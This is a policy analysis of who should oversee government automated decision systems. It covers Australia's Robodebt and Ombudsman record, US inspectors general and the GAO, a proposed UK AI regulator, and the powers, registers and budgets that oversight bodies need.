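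The power will be of limited use for some time. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, an agency may not have to keep many of the documents that a body investigating its benefits system wants to see.

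### Inspectors general and the GAO in the United States

The United States has oversight bodies both inside and outside its agencies. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general work within federal agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can start their own investigations and demand documents. Their weakness is independence, because the president can dismiss those in the largest agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once without doing so.

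The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected. The president appoints its head, with the Senate's consent, to a single 15-year term and cannot dismiss them. GAO has a legal right to agency records and publishes most of its reports. It can start some work itself, but most of its topics come from Congress, so a system that interests no committee may go unreviewed for a long time. Like an ombudsman, GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them.

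The difference between a new executive-branch regulator and GAO became more important on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) explains that the decision ended a 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress could still create a new AI regulator in the executive branch, but the president could probably dismiss its head. GAO's legal position is different because it belongs to the legislative branch.

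Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what government does. Voters can hold a president to account for an agency he controls, but they don't elect auditors. This is a real argument against letting an independent body make policy, but a much weaker one against a body that only investigates and reports, since elected politicians still decide what to do about its findings. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has weakened, but thinks it is wrong to seek a remedy that makes agencies less expert.

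These bodies would have many uses of AI to review. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611, including 445 that agencies classed as high-impact. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system that affects their decisions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. This would give an inspector general or GAO much of the evidence that reviewers now have to reconstruct. He also suggests that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI against set standards. The choice of auditor would then matter even more, because a careless audit would make a faulty system harder to challenge in court.

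## Should oversight go to an existing independent body?

The royal commission into Robodebt left Australia's choice of auditor open in July 2023, when it recommended that the government consider "establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives the full wording of recommendation 17.2. The body would examine each system's technical aspects, fairness, any bias and ease of use. The list does not include lawfulness, although Robodebt's central fault was that it had no legal basis.

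The commission also made a companion recommendation, 17.1, for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

### Three years of consideration

The government accepted both recommendations later in 2023, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but it had agreed only to consider a monitoring body. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted a recommendation to establish one, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported. That overstates what the government agreed to, but she was right that no such body exists.

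The Attorney-General's Department put the legal framework first and said the framework would inform the later decision about a body. Its staff found 46 pieces of legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include detailed safeguards, while others only grant the authority. The department then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In an August 2025 update, its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) says the department will use the responses to carry out recommendation 17.1 and does not mention 17.2. One response, *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, objected that the department was concentrating on legislation and neglecting enforcement and accountability.

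The Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee in March 2026 that it was still developing the framework, which will cover fixed-rule software as well as AI. In July, ministers listed the framework as one of five priorities in the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, but did not give a completion date or name an oversight body. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the royal commission had recommended the same thing three years earlier. The country's new AI Safety Institute will not provide this oversight, because it tests advanced AI models and the government has ruled out making it a regulator.

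A monitoring body could have started checking agencies' software in 2023 without waiting for new rules, because agencies already have to obey the statutes they administer. Robodebt and the automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments both broke existing law. There is still a reasonable argument for writing the rules before appointing someone to enforce them. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, says that the Commonwealth Ombudsman offers only a very limited safeguard without a mandatory framework and more resources.

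Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would both create the framework and choose the monitor. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main parts, including risk assessments, a human override for high-risk systems, and review and audit functions for the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman would also oversee a public register of automated systems, according to an article on her website (Kate Chaney, 2026). Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, but this one shows that parliament could expand an existing body's role by adding a fairly short list of functions.

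### The case for an existing body

The Ombudsman could start at once. He opened the aged care investigation about five months after the algorithm took over funding decisions, and reported six months later. A new body would first need an Act, a head, staff and working arrangements with every large agency. But starting early achieves little if nobody in the office can test software, and monitoring could make ordinary complaints wait longer. Choosing an existing body doesn't guarantee speed either. Most EU governments chose existing bodies to enforce the AI Act, yet many missed the deadline for naming them. Still, a new body would have to recruit the same scarce engineers, and could do nothing until it had some staff. Meanwhile, the Ombudsman's lawyers could compare important systems with the current statutes, the check that would have exposed the jobseeker fault.

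The office also has legal powers that parliament would have to create for a new body, such as the power to demand an agency's legal advice. These powers suit an investigation better than continuous monitoring, because an investigator can demand any document about a system but first has to know that the system exists. The Ombudsman also can't order a change. But parliament can amend the Ombudsman Act, and has done so since Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* described the proposal to give investigators remote access to agencies' computer systems, a power that is now in the Act.

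Independence is harder to judge in advance. A statute can protect the head of a new body from dismissal, but nobody will know how that person behaves under pressure until a finding could embarrass a minister. The present Ombudsman has published such findings about the jobseeker penalties and the aged care algorithm. But his office also cleared Robodebt in 2017. That failure is serious enough to need separate treatment, but parliament can at least learn from it what to repair, whereas a new body's weaknesses would be unknown.

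Supporters of an ombudsman also argue that complaints show the office where people are being harmed. This argument is weaker for software, because people can't complain about a system they don't know about. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, found that only four of the 23 agencies it checked disclosed automating decisions in the information they must publish about their operations. Outside sources suggested that two more were probably automating decisions without disclosing it there. Complaints did not expose the jobseeker fault either. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) objects to waiting "for public complaints before checking a computer's homework". Complaints are still valuable because they describe in detail what happened to a person, which log files do not, but an ombudsman would also need a register and random samples.

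A better argument is that an ombudsman can examine officials and software together. The jobseeker fault lay between the official's step and the program's, and an AI regulator might never have looked for it, because the program followed fixed rules. Chaney finds the same gap in Australia's policy on government AI, which does not cover the simpler software behind most automated decisions. However, a general complaints office may treat software as one more topic alongside delayed letters and rude staff, so that no one there learns how a statistical model fails. Parliament could avoid the gap in coverage by giving a new body authority over all automated decisions, whatever the technology, but that body might still be unable to review human decisions. In the jobseeker case, it could not then have examined the earlier decisions about demerits and excuses.

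The last argument against a new AI body is that it would add boundaries between offices. An older Australian with too little home care may already deal with the department, the aged care complaints body, the Ombudsman and possibly a tribunal, and a new body would be another office that might send them elsewhere. Advocates of a new regulator reply that people are already lost among existing bodies and need a single place to go. In the UK, Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with responsibilities related to AI. A single place to go would help people, but it would remove boundaries only if other regulators gave up some of their powers. If all 13 kept theirs, adding a fourteenth would raise the number of pairs of regulators that might need an agreement from 78 to 91.

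### How the Ombudsman came to clear Robodebt

Robodebt is the hardest case for anyone who wants to give oversight to the Ombudsman. By the end of 2016 the scheme had been publicly criticised for inaccurate debts, and some people had suggested that income averaging was unlawful. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. The Ombudsman investigated on his own initiative and, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy.

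The department then resumed the scheme and continued it until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. That advice came 29 months after the Ombudsman's report, and throughout that time officials could answer critics by pointing to an independent investigation.

The Ombudsman's staff had not received an honest account. In 2014, internal lawyers had advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be lawful. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson, then a senior official there, failed to mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The department also had legal advice from 2017, which the commission considered wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote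 it.

The Ombudsman's office later received both advices in a single document, along with an explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014, so the earlier warning no longer applied. According to the royal commission, this explanation was false and Wilson knew it. The commission also found that Wilson was involved in a deliberate decision to withhold the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered much the same scheme.

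The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal public sector. The NACC began investigating in April 2025 and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 it found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell for misleading other officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet.

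The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the other four people had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Catherine Halbert, whom the royal commission had also criticised over the department's dealings with the Ombudsman. The two findings about her do not necessarily conflict, because the anti-corruption commission had to apply a statutory definition of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, as there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. This was partly because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions people made during the investigation.

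The deception explains much of the Ombudsman's error, but not all of it. By the end of the investigation, his office had two conflicting legal opinions and an explanation from the department whose policy was in question. It could have demanded the 2014 instructions or paid for its own legal opinion. The Ombudsman Act also provides a way to get an advisory opinion from the tribunal, whose members began to set aside averaged debts that same year. An investigator has reason to take these steps whenever the answer depends on a claim that nobody outside the department has checked, even without suspecting officials of lying.

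The anti-corruption commission made no new recommendations because it thought the royal commission's reforms, including changes to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, should prevent a repeat. Agencies have carried out those reforms, which make it easier for the Ombudsman to find a hidden document, but an investigator still has to ask what the missing document would show.

### Whether a new body would have done better

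A new regulator would have received the same explanation from the same officials. It might have done worse if its staff had been mainly engineers, because the averaging was simple arithmetic and the software performed it as designed. Reviewers looking at the matters in recommendation 17.2 would probably have found that the system was hard to use and often inaccurate. But they could have recommended only better letters and an easier website, which would have reduced complaints without making the scheme lawful.

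Random checks would have helped more. Reviewers could have taken a few dozen debts calculated from averaged income and compared them with people's payslips. If 20% of the debts had been wrong, checking 14 at random would have given reviewers a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A lawyer could then have asked what law allowed the department to demand money based on an average. Either kind of body could do this work if it had both statistical and legal skills.

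A new body might have been less trusting of agencies. The Ombudsman's staff resolve thousands of complaints with the cooperation of the same few agencies, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no sign that this caused the 2017 error, but it is a fair concern about any complaints office. A specialist regulator would soon face similar pressure because it would also rely on agencies for data, test systems and early warnings.

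Continuing oversight would have helped most clearly by requiring the oversight body to revisit its findings. The 2017 investigation ended with a report, while tribunal members went on setting debts aside. A body with a duty to revisit its findings would have had to explain why they disagreed with its conclusion. Parliament can impose that duty on an ombudsman as easily as on a new regulator.

The office's recent work is some evidence that it has improved. The jobseeker investigation is the weaker example, because lawyers had already told the department about the problem. In the aged care investigation, the Ombudsman compared what the department said about its trials with what it had actually tested, which is the kind of checking his predecessor's office needed to do in 2017. One good report does not prove that future investigators will do the same, so the office's procedures should include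 this check.

### Problems inside the UK Information Commission

A regulator that is independent of ministers can still be poorly led. In February 2026, the UK's data protection authority, then called the Information Commissioner's Office, ordered an independent investigation into the conduct of its head. By June the investigator had upheld multiple allegations, and the commissioner resigned. Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state whose department sponsors the regulator, announced a further review on 26 November in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (Nandy, 2026).

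The barrister Karon Monaghan will examine how staff raise concerns, how leaders respond and how the regulator works with its sponsoring department. She will not reopen the allegations or make findings about named individuals. Her report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Nandy has promised to publish it. The regulator has become the Information Commission, and a new board took over at the end of September.

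This weakens any claim that a regulator is a safe choice merely because it is established. The UK government is waiting to learn whether the problems went beyond one person, and it would be sensible to read Monaghan's report before giving the Information Commission a large new role. However, the regulator itself commissioned the investigation that led to its head's departure. A new body would need a similar way to hold its own head to account, and would have no long-serving staff who know how to use it.

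The review also creates a small conflict of interest, because a minister has appointed someone to examine a regulator that can investigate her department. Nandy says the reviewer will work independently of both, and the two organisations consulted each other on the terms of reference. Publishing the terms and the final report makes interference harder, but an appointment by a parliamentary committee would have removed the conflict. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is also a single office-holder, so Australia should decide who would handle serious allegations against him before it adds to his powers.

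### The British proposal for a new regulator

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026. After ten public evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, it called for a single independent AI regulator created by statute. The committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but nobody coordinates them. It also objected that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations often know less about the risks.

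Existing regulators usually act only once a system is in use. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, they lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily.

The committee wants the new regulator to have much stronger powers than an ombudsman. According to a summary of the report on the legal website Mondaq, the regulator would approve high-risk uses in advance, ban or withdraw dangerous systems, and issue mandatory codes. It could also order a remedy for an individual without making that person pay for a court case. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the regulator would be the central contact for anyone worried about the use of AI.

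Three regulators had given the committee a more cautious view in February. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said the office had sufficient powers to intervene, and it told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The office was also about to gain powers to compel witnesses and to demand technical reports at the provider's expense. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its main difficulty was capacity, after its budget had been frozen for years. Andrew Breeze of the communications regulator Ofcom could not immediately think of an AI harm that none of them covered, though he mentioned chatbots and image generators at the edge of Ofcom's remit.

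The regulators were open to a coordinating body, and Ofcom wanted any such body to delegate to it the matters in which Ofcom already had expertise. The regulators have an interest in whether a powerful new regulator is created, since it might take over some of their work and money, but they also know from daily practice which powers they lack. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned them, they said that none of them could refuse approval for a new AI product. Their answer supports part of the committee's case.

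Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one regulator for every sector could lack specialist knowledge and apply the same approach to very different uses. They also report concern in the technology industry that heavy regulation would suit AI poorly, because developers keep updating products after release. The committee tries to address such concerns by reserving the strictest duties for the riskiest systems.

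The government has not committed to a new regulator. MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* reports that its spokesperson first responded by saying that AI brings opportunities and risks and that the UK has the best-resourced security institute in the world. This does not answer the committee's complaint that the institute has no statutory powers. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, but on 17 November Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has accused the government of lacking urgency. In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he argues that a wait-and-see approach means noticing growing risks too late.

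### What carries over to government decisions

The committee's regulator would supervise private developers, employers and public authorities, and several of the committee's reasons for it depend on that wide remit. A company that sells an AI model to thousands of customers may be the only party able to fix it, so someone needs authority over the company. But when a benefits department writes its own rules into software, it is both developer and user, and is already responsible for the decision. If it buys a model from a large supplier, it can insist on test results and access to records in the contract, which a small business can't easily do.

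Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which nobody would sell without a specialist regulator. The comparison is useful for products that are finished when they reach the market, but less so for benefits software, which can become unlawful when parliament changes "must" to "may" in legislation. Someone has to keep checking the software against the law after it is approved.

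Advance approval also creates a conflict of interest for the regulator. If it approves a benefits system and people later report wrong decisions, an investigation may reveal that the regulator's own staff missed the fault. The regulator would then have a reason to blame the agency or define the fault narrowly. An ombudsman who had no part in the approval can investigate more freely. Governments that want approval before launch could assign it to a different body, or at least to different staff.

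The committee's concern about secrecy applies fully to government, because people cannot choose a different supplier to the state. Stephenson gave the example of child benefit, where the UK tax authority used data to look for claimants who had left the country. She said that in 63% of the cases, people had not left permanently. Some had probably returned by land through Ireland, which the data did not show. She also said social security might need additional regulation or support, so her evidence supports the committee more than a simple defence of existing bodies would.

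The proposal for individual remedies also carries over, but for a different reason. Tribunals can already replace many government decisions, so most claimants do not need an AI regulator to do the same. But there is no way to correct every affected decision after a system review finds a common fault. A body that could order an agency to reopen every case would improve on the present arrangement. Parliament could give an ombudsman this power, but the office would then need formal hearings and a right of appeal, and might lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

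The choice also depends on the institutions a country already has. The UK's parliamentary ombudsman has long had to wait for a complaint before investigating a department, so Britain can't copy the Australian model without changing the law. The National Audit Office would be a closer match for system reviews, though it does not handle individual complaints. Even so, the committee's evidence supports creating a new regulator of private AI companies more strongly than it supports moving oversight of benefits, visas and care away from existing bodies.

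### Arrangements between the two

Parliament could create a specialist unit inside an existing body, such as an ombudsman's office. The unit would bring together administrative lawyers, engineers and statisticians, and use the office's existing powers. Unlike the Dutch coordinating unit, it would investigate systems as well as report on risks. Ofcom's experience suggests that an established regulator can recruit technical people. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

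The host body might borrow the unit's staff whenever complaints rise, or bury the unit's findings in a general annual report. The law could require the unit to publish its own programme and results. Chaney's bill would do something close to this, and nearly 80% of the 761 people who answered her constituency survey supported independent oversight. The respondents were not a random sample of Australians, and their support for independent oversight does not show which body should provide it.

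A lead body with duties to cooperate would suit a country where several regulators have good claims to the work. The lead would keep the register, receive reports of faults and decide within a set time who investigates. Suppose someone reports that a visa tool refuses people from one country too often. The lead might send the discrimination question to a human rights body and the legal question to the ombudsman, and remain responsible for telling the complainant what happened.

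Voluntary cooperation is a weaker version of this. Four UK regulators have worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum since July 2020. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a member, but worked with the forum on a single project about fairness in AI. Regulators may also need legal permission to share what they learn. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told MPs and peers that information-sharing gateways would help stop large companies playing one regulator off against another, Computer Weekly reported. Departments could do the same to their reviewers, for example by telling one that a system is only advisory and another that its results are binding. A lead body that saw both answers would notice the contradiction.

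Parliament could also give the job to an existing body now and set a date for an independent review of whether a new one is needed. A simple example shows when this makes sense, though its figures are invented because no one has measured how many faults either kind of body catches. Suppose ten serious faults arise in government software each year. An existing body that starts today would catch four of them. A new body would catch six, but would take three years to open.

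| Years from now | Existing body only | New body only | Existing body, replaced after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 30 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 48 |
| 15 | 60 | 72 | 84 |

On these numbers, waiting for a new, better body takes nine years to match the total from keeping the existing one. Starting with the existing body and replacing it later is best over any period, provided that the replacement happens. It may not happen, because a government with a tolerable arrangement has less reason to build a better one. If *q* is the chance of replacement after three years, the expected total over 15 years is 60 + 24*q*, which is higher than the total from waiting for the new body only if *q* is above one half. The comparison also assumes that the new body would open on time, which is optimistic for a country that has already spent more than three years considering one. If the new body would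 catch no more faults than the existing one, there is no reason to replace the existing one.

The Act therefore has to set the date of the review. Official documents already give two different years for the review of automation in the disability scheme, and a promise to look again "in due course" would be even easier to forget. The national auditor or a parliamentary committee should appoint the reviewers, since both the government and the body under review have an interest in the result.

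The Act should also specify what the reviewers will measure. They could count how many serious faults the body itself found and how many were exposed by journalists, tribunals or lawyers working on something else. They could also record how long each faulty system kept running after the first legal warning, and check whether outside experts agree with the body's decisions on a random sample of systems it cleared. Three years may be too short to judge rare failures, but it is long enough to find out whether the body lacks engineers or agencies ignore its requests. If the reviewers recommend a new body, the government should have six months to introduce a bill or explain to parliament why it disagrees, and the existing body should keep the job until a replacement is ready.

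## The powers, staff and money the oversight body needs

Parliament can give an existing body the oversight job with a short amendment, but a new power may be useless without several others. In March 2024, DEWR received draft legal advice about the software that was cancelling jobseekers' payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not have stopped the cancellations then, even with the legal power to do so, because DEWR did not tell him about the problem for another eight months. An oversight body has to know which systems exist, hear about faults, see the code and records, test the software, and employ people who understand the results. It also needs money that nobody can divert, deadlines for agencies' replies, and a way to get a binding result when an agency ignores its advice.

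### Finding the systems

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked how much an outsider could learn about automated decisions from agencies' websites. Its staff found 64 statutes that authorise automation and 23 agencies with the authority to use it. They then searched each agency's website, its AI transparency statement and the information that freedom of information law requires it to publish. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

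Four of the 23 agencies (17%) had disclosed automation, but some of the others may have had nothing to disclose. An agency can have the authority to automate without using it, and the office did not ask the agencies whether they used theirs. It found outside evidence of automation at only two of the other 19, so four of the six known users had disclosed it. For the remaining 17, nobody outside the agency can tell whether there is a system to check.

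IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an agency that said in its AI statement that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement can still be accurate, because a fee calculator that follows fixed rules is not AI. A register limited to AI would therefore omit the calculator, as it would have omitted Robodebt.

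Existing disclosure rules help only a little. Under freedom of information law, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. But people can't use this protection until they discover the rule. From 10 December 2026, agencies must also describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies, including decisions that software substantially helps to make, according to IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land* (2026). This requirement covers fixed rules as well as AI, but agencies only have to list types of decision, so two programs with different faults could appear as a single entry.

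Someone also has to check what agencies publish. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found no AI transparency statement for 30 public bodies that might need one, although the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of them exempt. The Information Commissioner's office rewrote its statement in October 2026 and left "XXXXX" where the date should be, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*.

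The oversight body could test whether a register is complete by comparing it with the 64 statutes and with agencies' software contracts. There should also be a penalty for leaving a system out. The agency could be barred from enforcing any debt or penalty the unregistered system had produced until a person had reviewed it. This would be fairer than making all the system's decisions invalid, which would punish people who had correctly received a payment.

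### What a register entry has to contain

An ombudsman may still learn little about a system in the register. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which lists 18 systems in use, including the benefits tool Avola. The researchers worked with four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. They then traced what could happen if the wrongly refused claimant in their hypothetical case complained.

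The complaint first goes back to the caseworker who handled the claim. If the person then goes to the ombudsman, the ombudsman needs to know how the software applies benefits law. The register shows only that the city completed a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" before launch without describing them. In the form's space for error measures, someone had written that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but nobody can know that without measuring the error.

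The company that built Avola may have tested it thoroughly, but the city's documents don't show this. The company also receives incident reports, and one participant could not tell whether the reports concerned people's cases or only technical failures. An ombudsman could therefore get every document the city holds and still be unable to check the software.

The study involved only eight people and one city, so it can't show how common these gaps are. It does suggest that a useful register entry would include the legal authority for the system, the version in use, the supplier, the tests and their results, the measured error rate, and the date a lawyer last compared the software with the statute. Most people would not read all this. One of the ombudsman's staff said the existing register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that their own work was more about the human side. The detailed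 entry is for investigators, and claimants need a plain explanation in their decision letter.

### Telling the overseer about faults

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Statement* (2026) says he chooses systemic investigations using complaint data, media reports and comments from outside groups, and that "sometimes" an agency contacts him to report its own mistake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act 1982* records that the royal commission into Robodebt recommended a legal duty for department heads to help the Ombudsman with any investigation. Such a duty doesn't make an agency report a fault that nobody is investigating.

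Agencies should have to notify the oversight body before they launch or substantially change a system, and within 14 days of learning about a serious fault. Lawyers first raised the jobseeker problem with DEWR in September 2023. Under a 14-day deadline, it would have reached the Ombudsman by mid-October 2023 instead of late November 2024.

Any credible warning to a senior official that a system may be unlawful should count as a serious fault and trigger the reporting deadline, as should any error that may affect more than, say, 50 people. If only formal legal advice counted, officials would have a reason not to ask for it. If the threshold for errors were much lower, the overseer would receive too many reports of spelling mistakes and brief outages.

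### Access to records and authority to test

The Ombudsman can already demand documents from agencies and contractors, but can only get documents that exist. Agencies should have to keep old versions of their software, the data each version used and the log of changes for as long as people can challenge the decisions. Without these records, an investigator may find a fault in today's software but be unable to show when it began. Agencies' contracts should also require suppliers to hand over test results and explain how the software works, so that a supplier can't refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy.

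The oversight body needs to test software as well as read its code. Deloitte found thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code in DEWR's penalty system, and working out their combined effect by reading them would be slow. An investigator can learn more in an afternoon by running 50 invented cases through the software. Parliament should give the body authority to require these tests, on a separate copy so that the invented cases don't trigger real payments or penalties. The body also has to confirm that the copy matches the version in use, or it could clear software that the agency has already replaced.

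### Whether agencies follow advice

The Ombudsman's follow-up reports give the best available evidence on non-binding recommendations. Anderson (2022), in *Did They Do What They Said They Would?*, counted 77 recommendations from investigations published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies accepted 73 and, by the time of the check, had fully implemented 32 of those, partly implemented 35 and not implemented 6. The report's headline figure of 92% combines full and partial implementation and leaves out the four recommendations that agencies refused. Agencies had fully implemented only 42% of all 77, although most had been given less than a year to do so.

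According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* (2024), agencies accepted 92% of the recommendations he made between July 2021 and October 2024. He monitored 153 recommendations and suggestions in that period, including some from earlier investigations, and found that agencies had fully or partly implemented 44 (29%). The office was still assessing 62% of the 153, some of which may have been complete, so it could not yet tell the public whether agencies had kept most of their promises.

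Agencies accepted 91% of recommendations in 2024-25, according to the most recent figures, in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026). The office counts partial acceptance as acceptance and has set a target of 75%. It doesn't aim for 100% because investigators might then make "safe" recommendations that agencies could easily accept. This is a good reason, but the plan sets no numerical target for implementation, which matters more to the people affected.

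An implementation rate that counts only accepted recommendations can hide the most important refusal. Suppose an ombudsman makes ten recommendations. The agency accepts nine about letters and training but refuses the tenth, which is to stop collecting unlawful debts. If it carries out the nine, its implementation rate is 100%, even though it is still collecting those debts.

The 2022 report also left out the Ombudsman's 2017 and 2019 reports on Robodebt, because the second had already followed up the first and the government had paused the programme in November 2019. It covered a third report, from April 2021, on the same scheme under its later name, the Income Compliance Program. Leaving out the earlier two makes sense administratively, but it removes the mistaken 2017 investigation from the figures. Including that investigation might not have helped much, because the department could have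 followed all of its advice and still raised unlawful debts.

Advice does sometimes work. After a complaint about a man known as Mr C, the Ombudsman made five recommendations to help people leaving detention get disability support, and the disability agency accepted and implemented all five. Advice also lets an agency depart from a recommendation when it has good reason. A taskforce had recommended that the Department of Defence send nearly all allegations of criminal abuse to the civilian justice system. Defence did not want to transfer a case automatically if the person had chosen to report it only to military police. The Ombudsman, who monitored the recommendation, decided that Defence's approach was appropriate. A binding order could have overridden the wishes of people who had reported abuse.

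These examples suggest that advice works best when an agency agrees about the problem and can afford the solution. They can't show how many changes the agencies would have made anyway.

### From advice to a binding result

Agencies should have 30 days to answer each recommendation, or 14 if people are still losing money. They should have to publish their reasons for any refusal. If an agency misses the deadline, the law should treat that as a refusal, so that the overseer can take the next step. The Ombudsman's performance measure already counts a missing reply as a refusal.

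The next step should depend on what the agency and the overseer disagree about. If they disagree about what the law requires, the overseer should be able to ask a court for a binding ruling. If they disagree about whether one person received the right amount, a tribunal can decide. If the agency is following the law but the overseer thinks the law is unfair, the minister should answer to parliament. The proposed override in aged care is a case of the last kind, because a court could not give assessors a power that the law withholds. If the Ombudsman could order an override, an unelected official would be making a decision that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

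Court cases take time, so there is also an argument for an emergency power to stop a system. A stop is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the suspected fault is real, *H* is the harm the faulty system would do if left running during that period, and *C* is the cost of stopping it. Suppose that pausing debt collection for four weeks would cost A$50,000 in interest and administration, while a fault would do A$1 million of harm. The overseer should stop collection if the chance of a fault is above 5%. Pausing a payment system could do A$800,000 of harm, so if a fault would again do A$1 million of harm, a pause would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 80%.

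The main objection to letting the overseer stop any system is that it could become part of the decision. An agency may treat the overseer's silence as approval, which would give the overseer the same conflict of interest as a regulator that approves systems before launch.

A narrow power would reduce this risk. The overseer could stop only adverse actions, such as cancelling payments or collecting debts, and only for 28 days unless a court agreed to an extension. A senior official who had not worked on the investigation would decide whether to stop a system. The Act should also state that a decision not to stop a system is not an approval. DEWR was making about 36 cancellations a month, so a 28-day stop from the end of March 2024 would have prevented about 33. Preventing the other 70 or so that came before DEWR's own pause in July would have required an extension.

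### Budgets and complaints at two Australian offices

The Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner could both take on part of this work, but neither has many staff to spare. The Ombudsman's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2026–27* includes about A$1.5 million in additional funding for the year, but average staffing is due to fall slightly, and spending on suppliers, which would include outside experts, is due to fall from A$9.4 million to A$4.8 million. In a survey, 37% of people who had complained to the Ombudsman were satisfied with its service, against a target of 65%.

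The office has more than 20 functions, from inspecting places of detention to handling students' complaints. Its corporate plan warns that new functions without new money reduce its ability to perform existing ones, and lists failing to keep pace with AI as a strategic risk. The office's organisation chart includes several investigation teams but none that specialises in examining agencies' software.

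The Information Commissioner's office is losing funding while its duties grow. IDM reports that the office will enforce the new rules on automated decisions, write a children's privacy code and oversee more than 100,000 additional small businesses. Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026) reported in May that privacy complaints had risen by 73% in the year to date. iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* (2026) quotes the Privacy Commissioner's warning that most new complaints would wait six to 12 months for substantial progress. The office has become faster at freedom of information reviews. OAIC (2026) told the Senate in February that it finished 80% of them within a year, despite a 55% rise in applications.

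| | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Information Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Annual government funding, 2026-27 | A$48.4 million, up 1.4% | A$36.6 million, down 8% |
| Average staff, 2026-27 | 330, down from 334 | 175, down from 176 |
| Complaints | 26,038 in 2025, up 19% | 3,295 about privacy in 2024-25 |
| Sign of strain | Met 53% of complaint-handling standards; target 80% | Long waits for new privacy complaints |

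The rise in complaints in data released by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2026) needs careful reading. The office received more complaints in 2020, before chatbots were common, than in 2025. Most of the increase from 2024 to 2025 came from the office's other functions, while complaints in its main federal jurisdiction rose from 10,857 to 11,834, less than a quarter of the overall increase.

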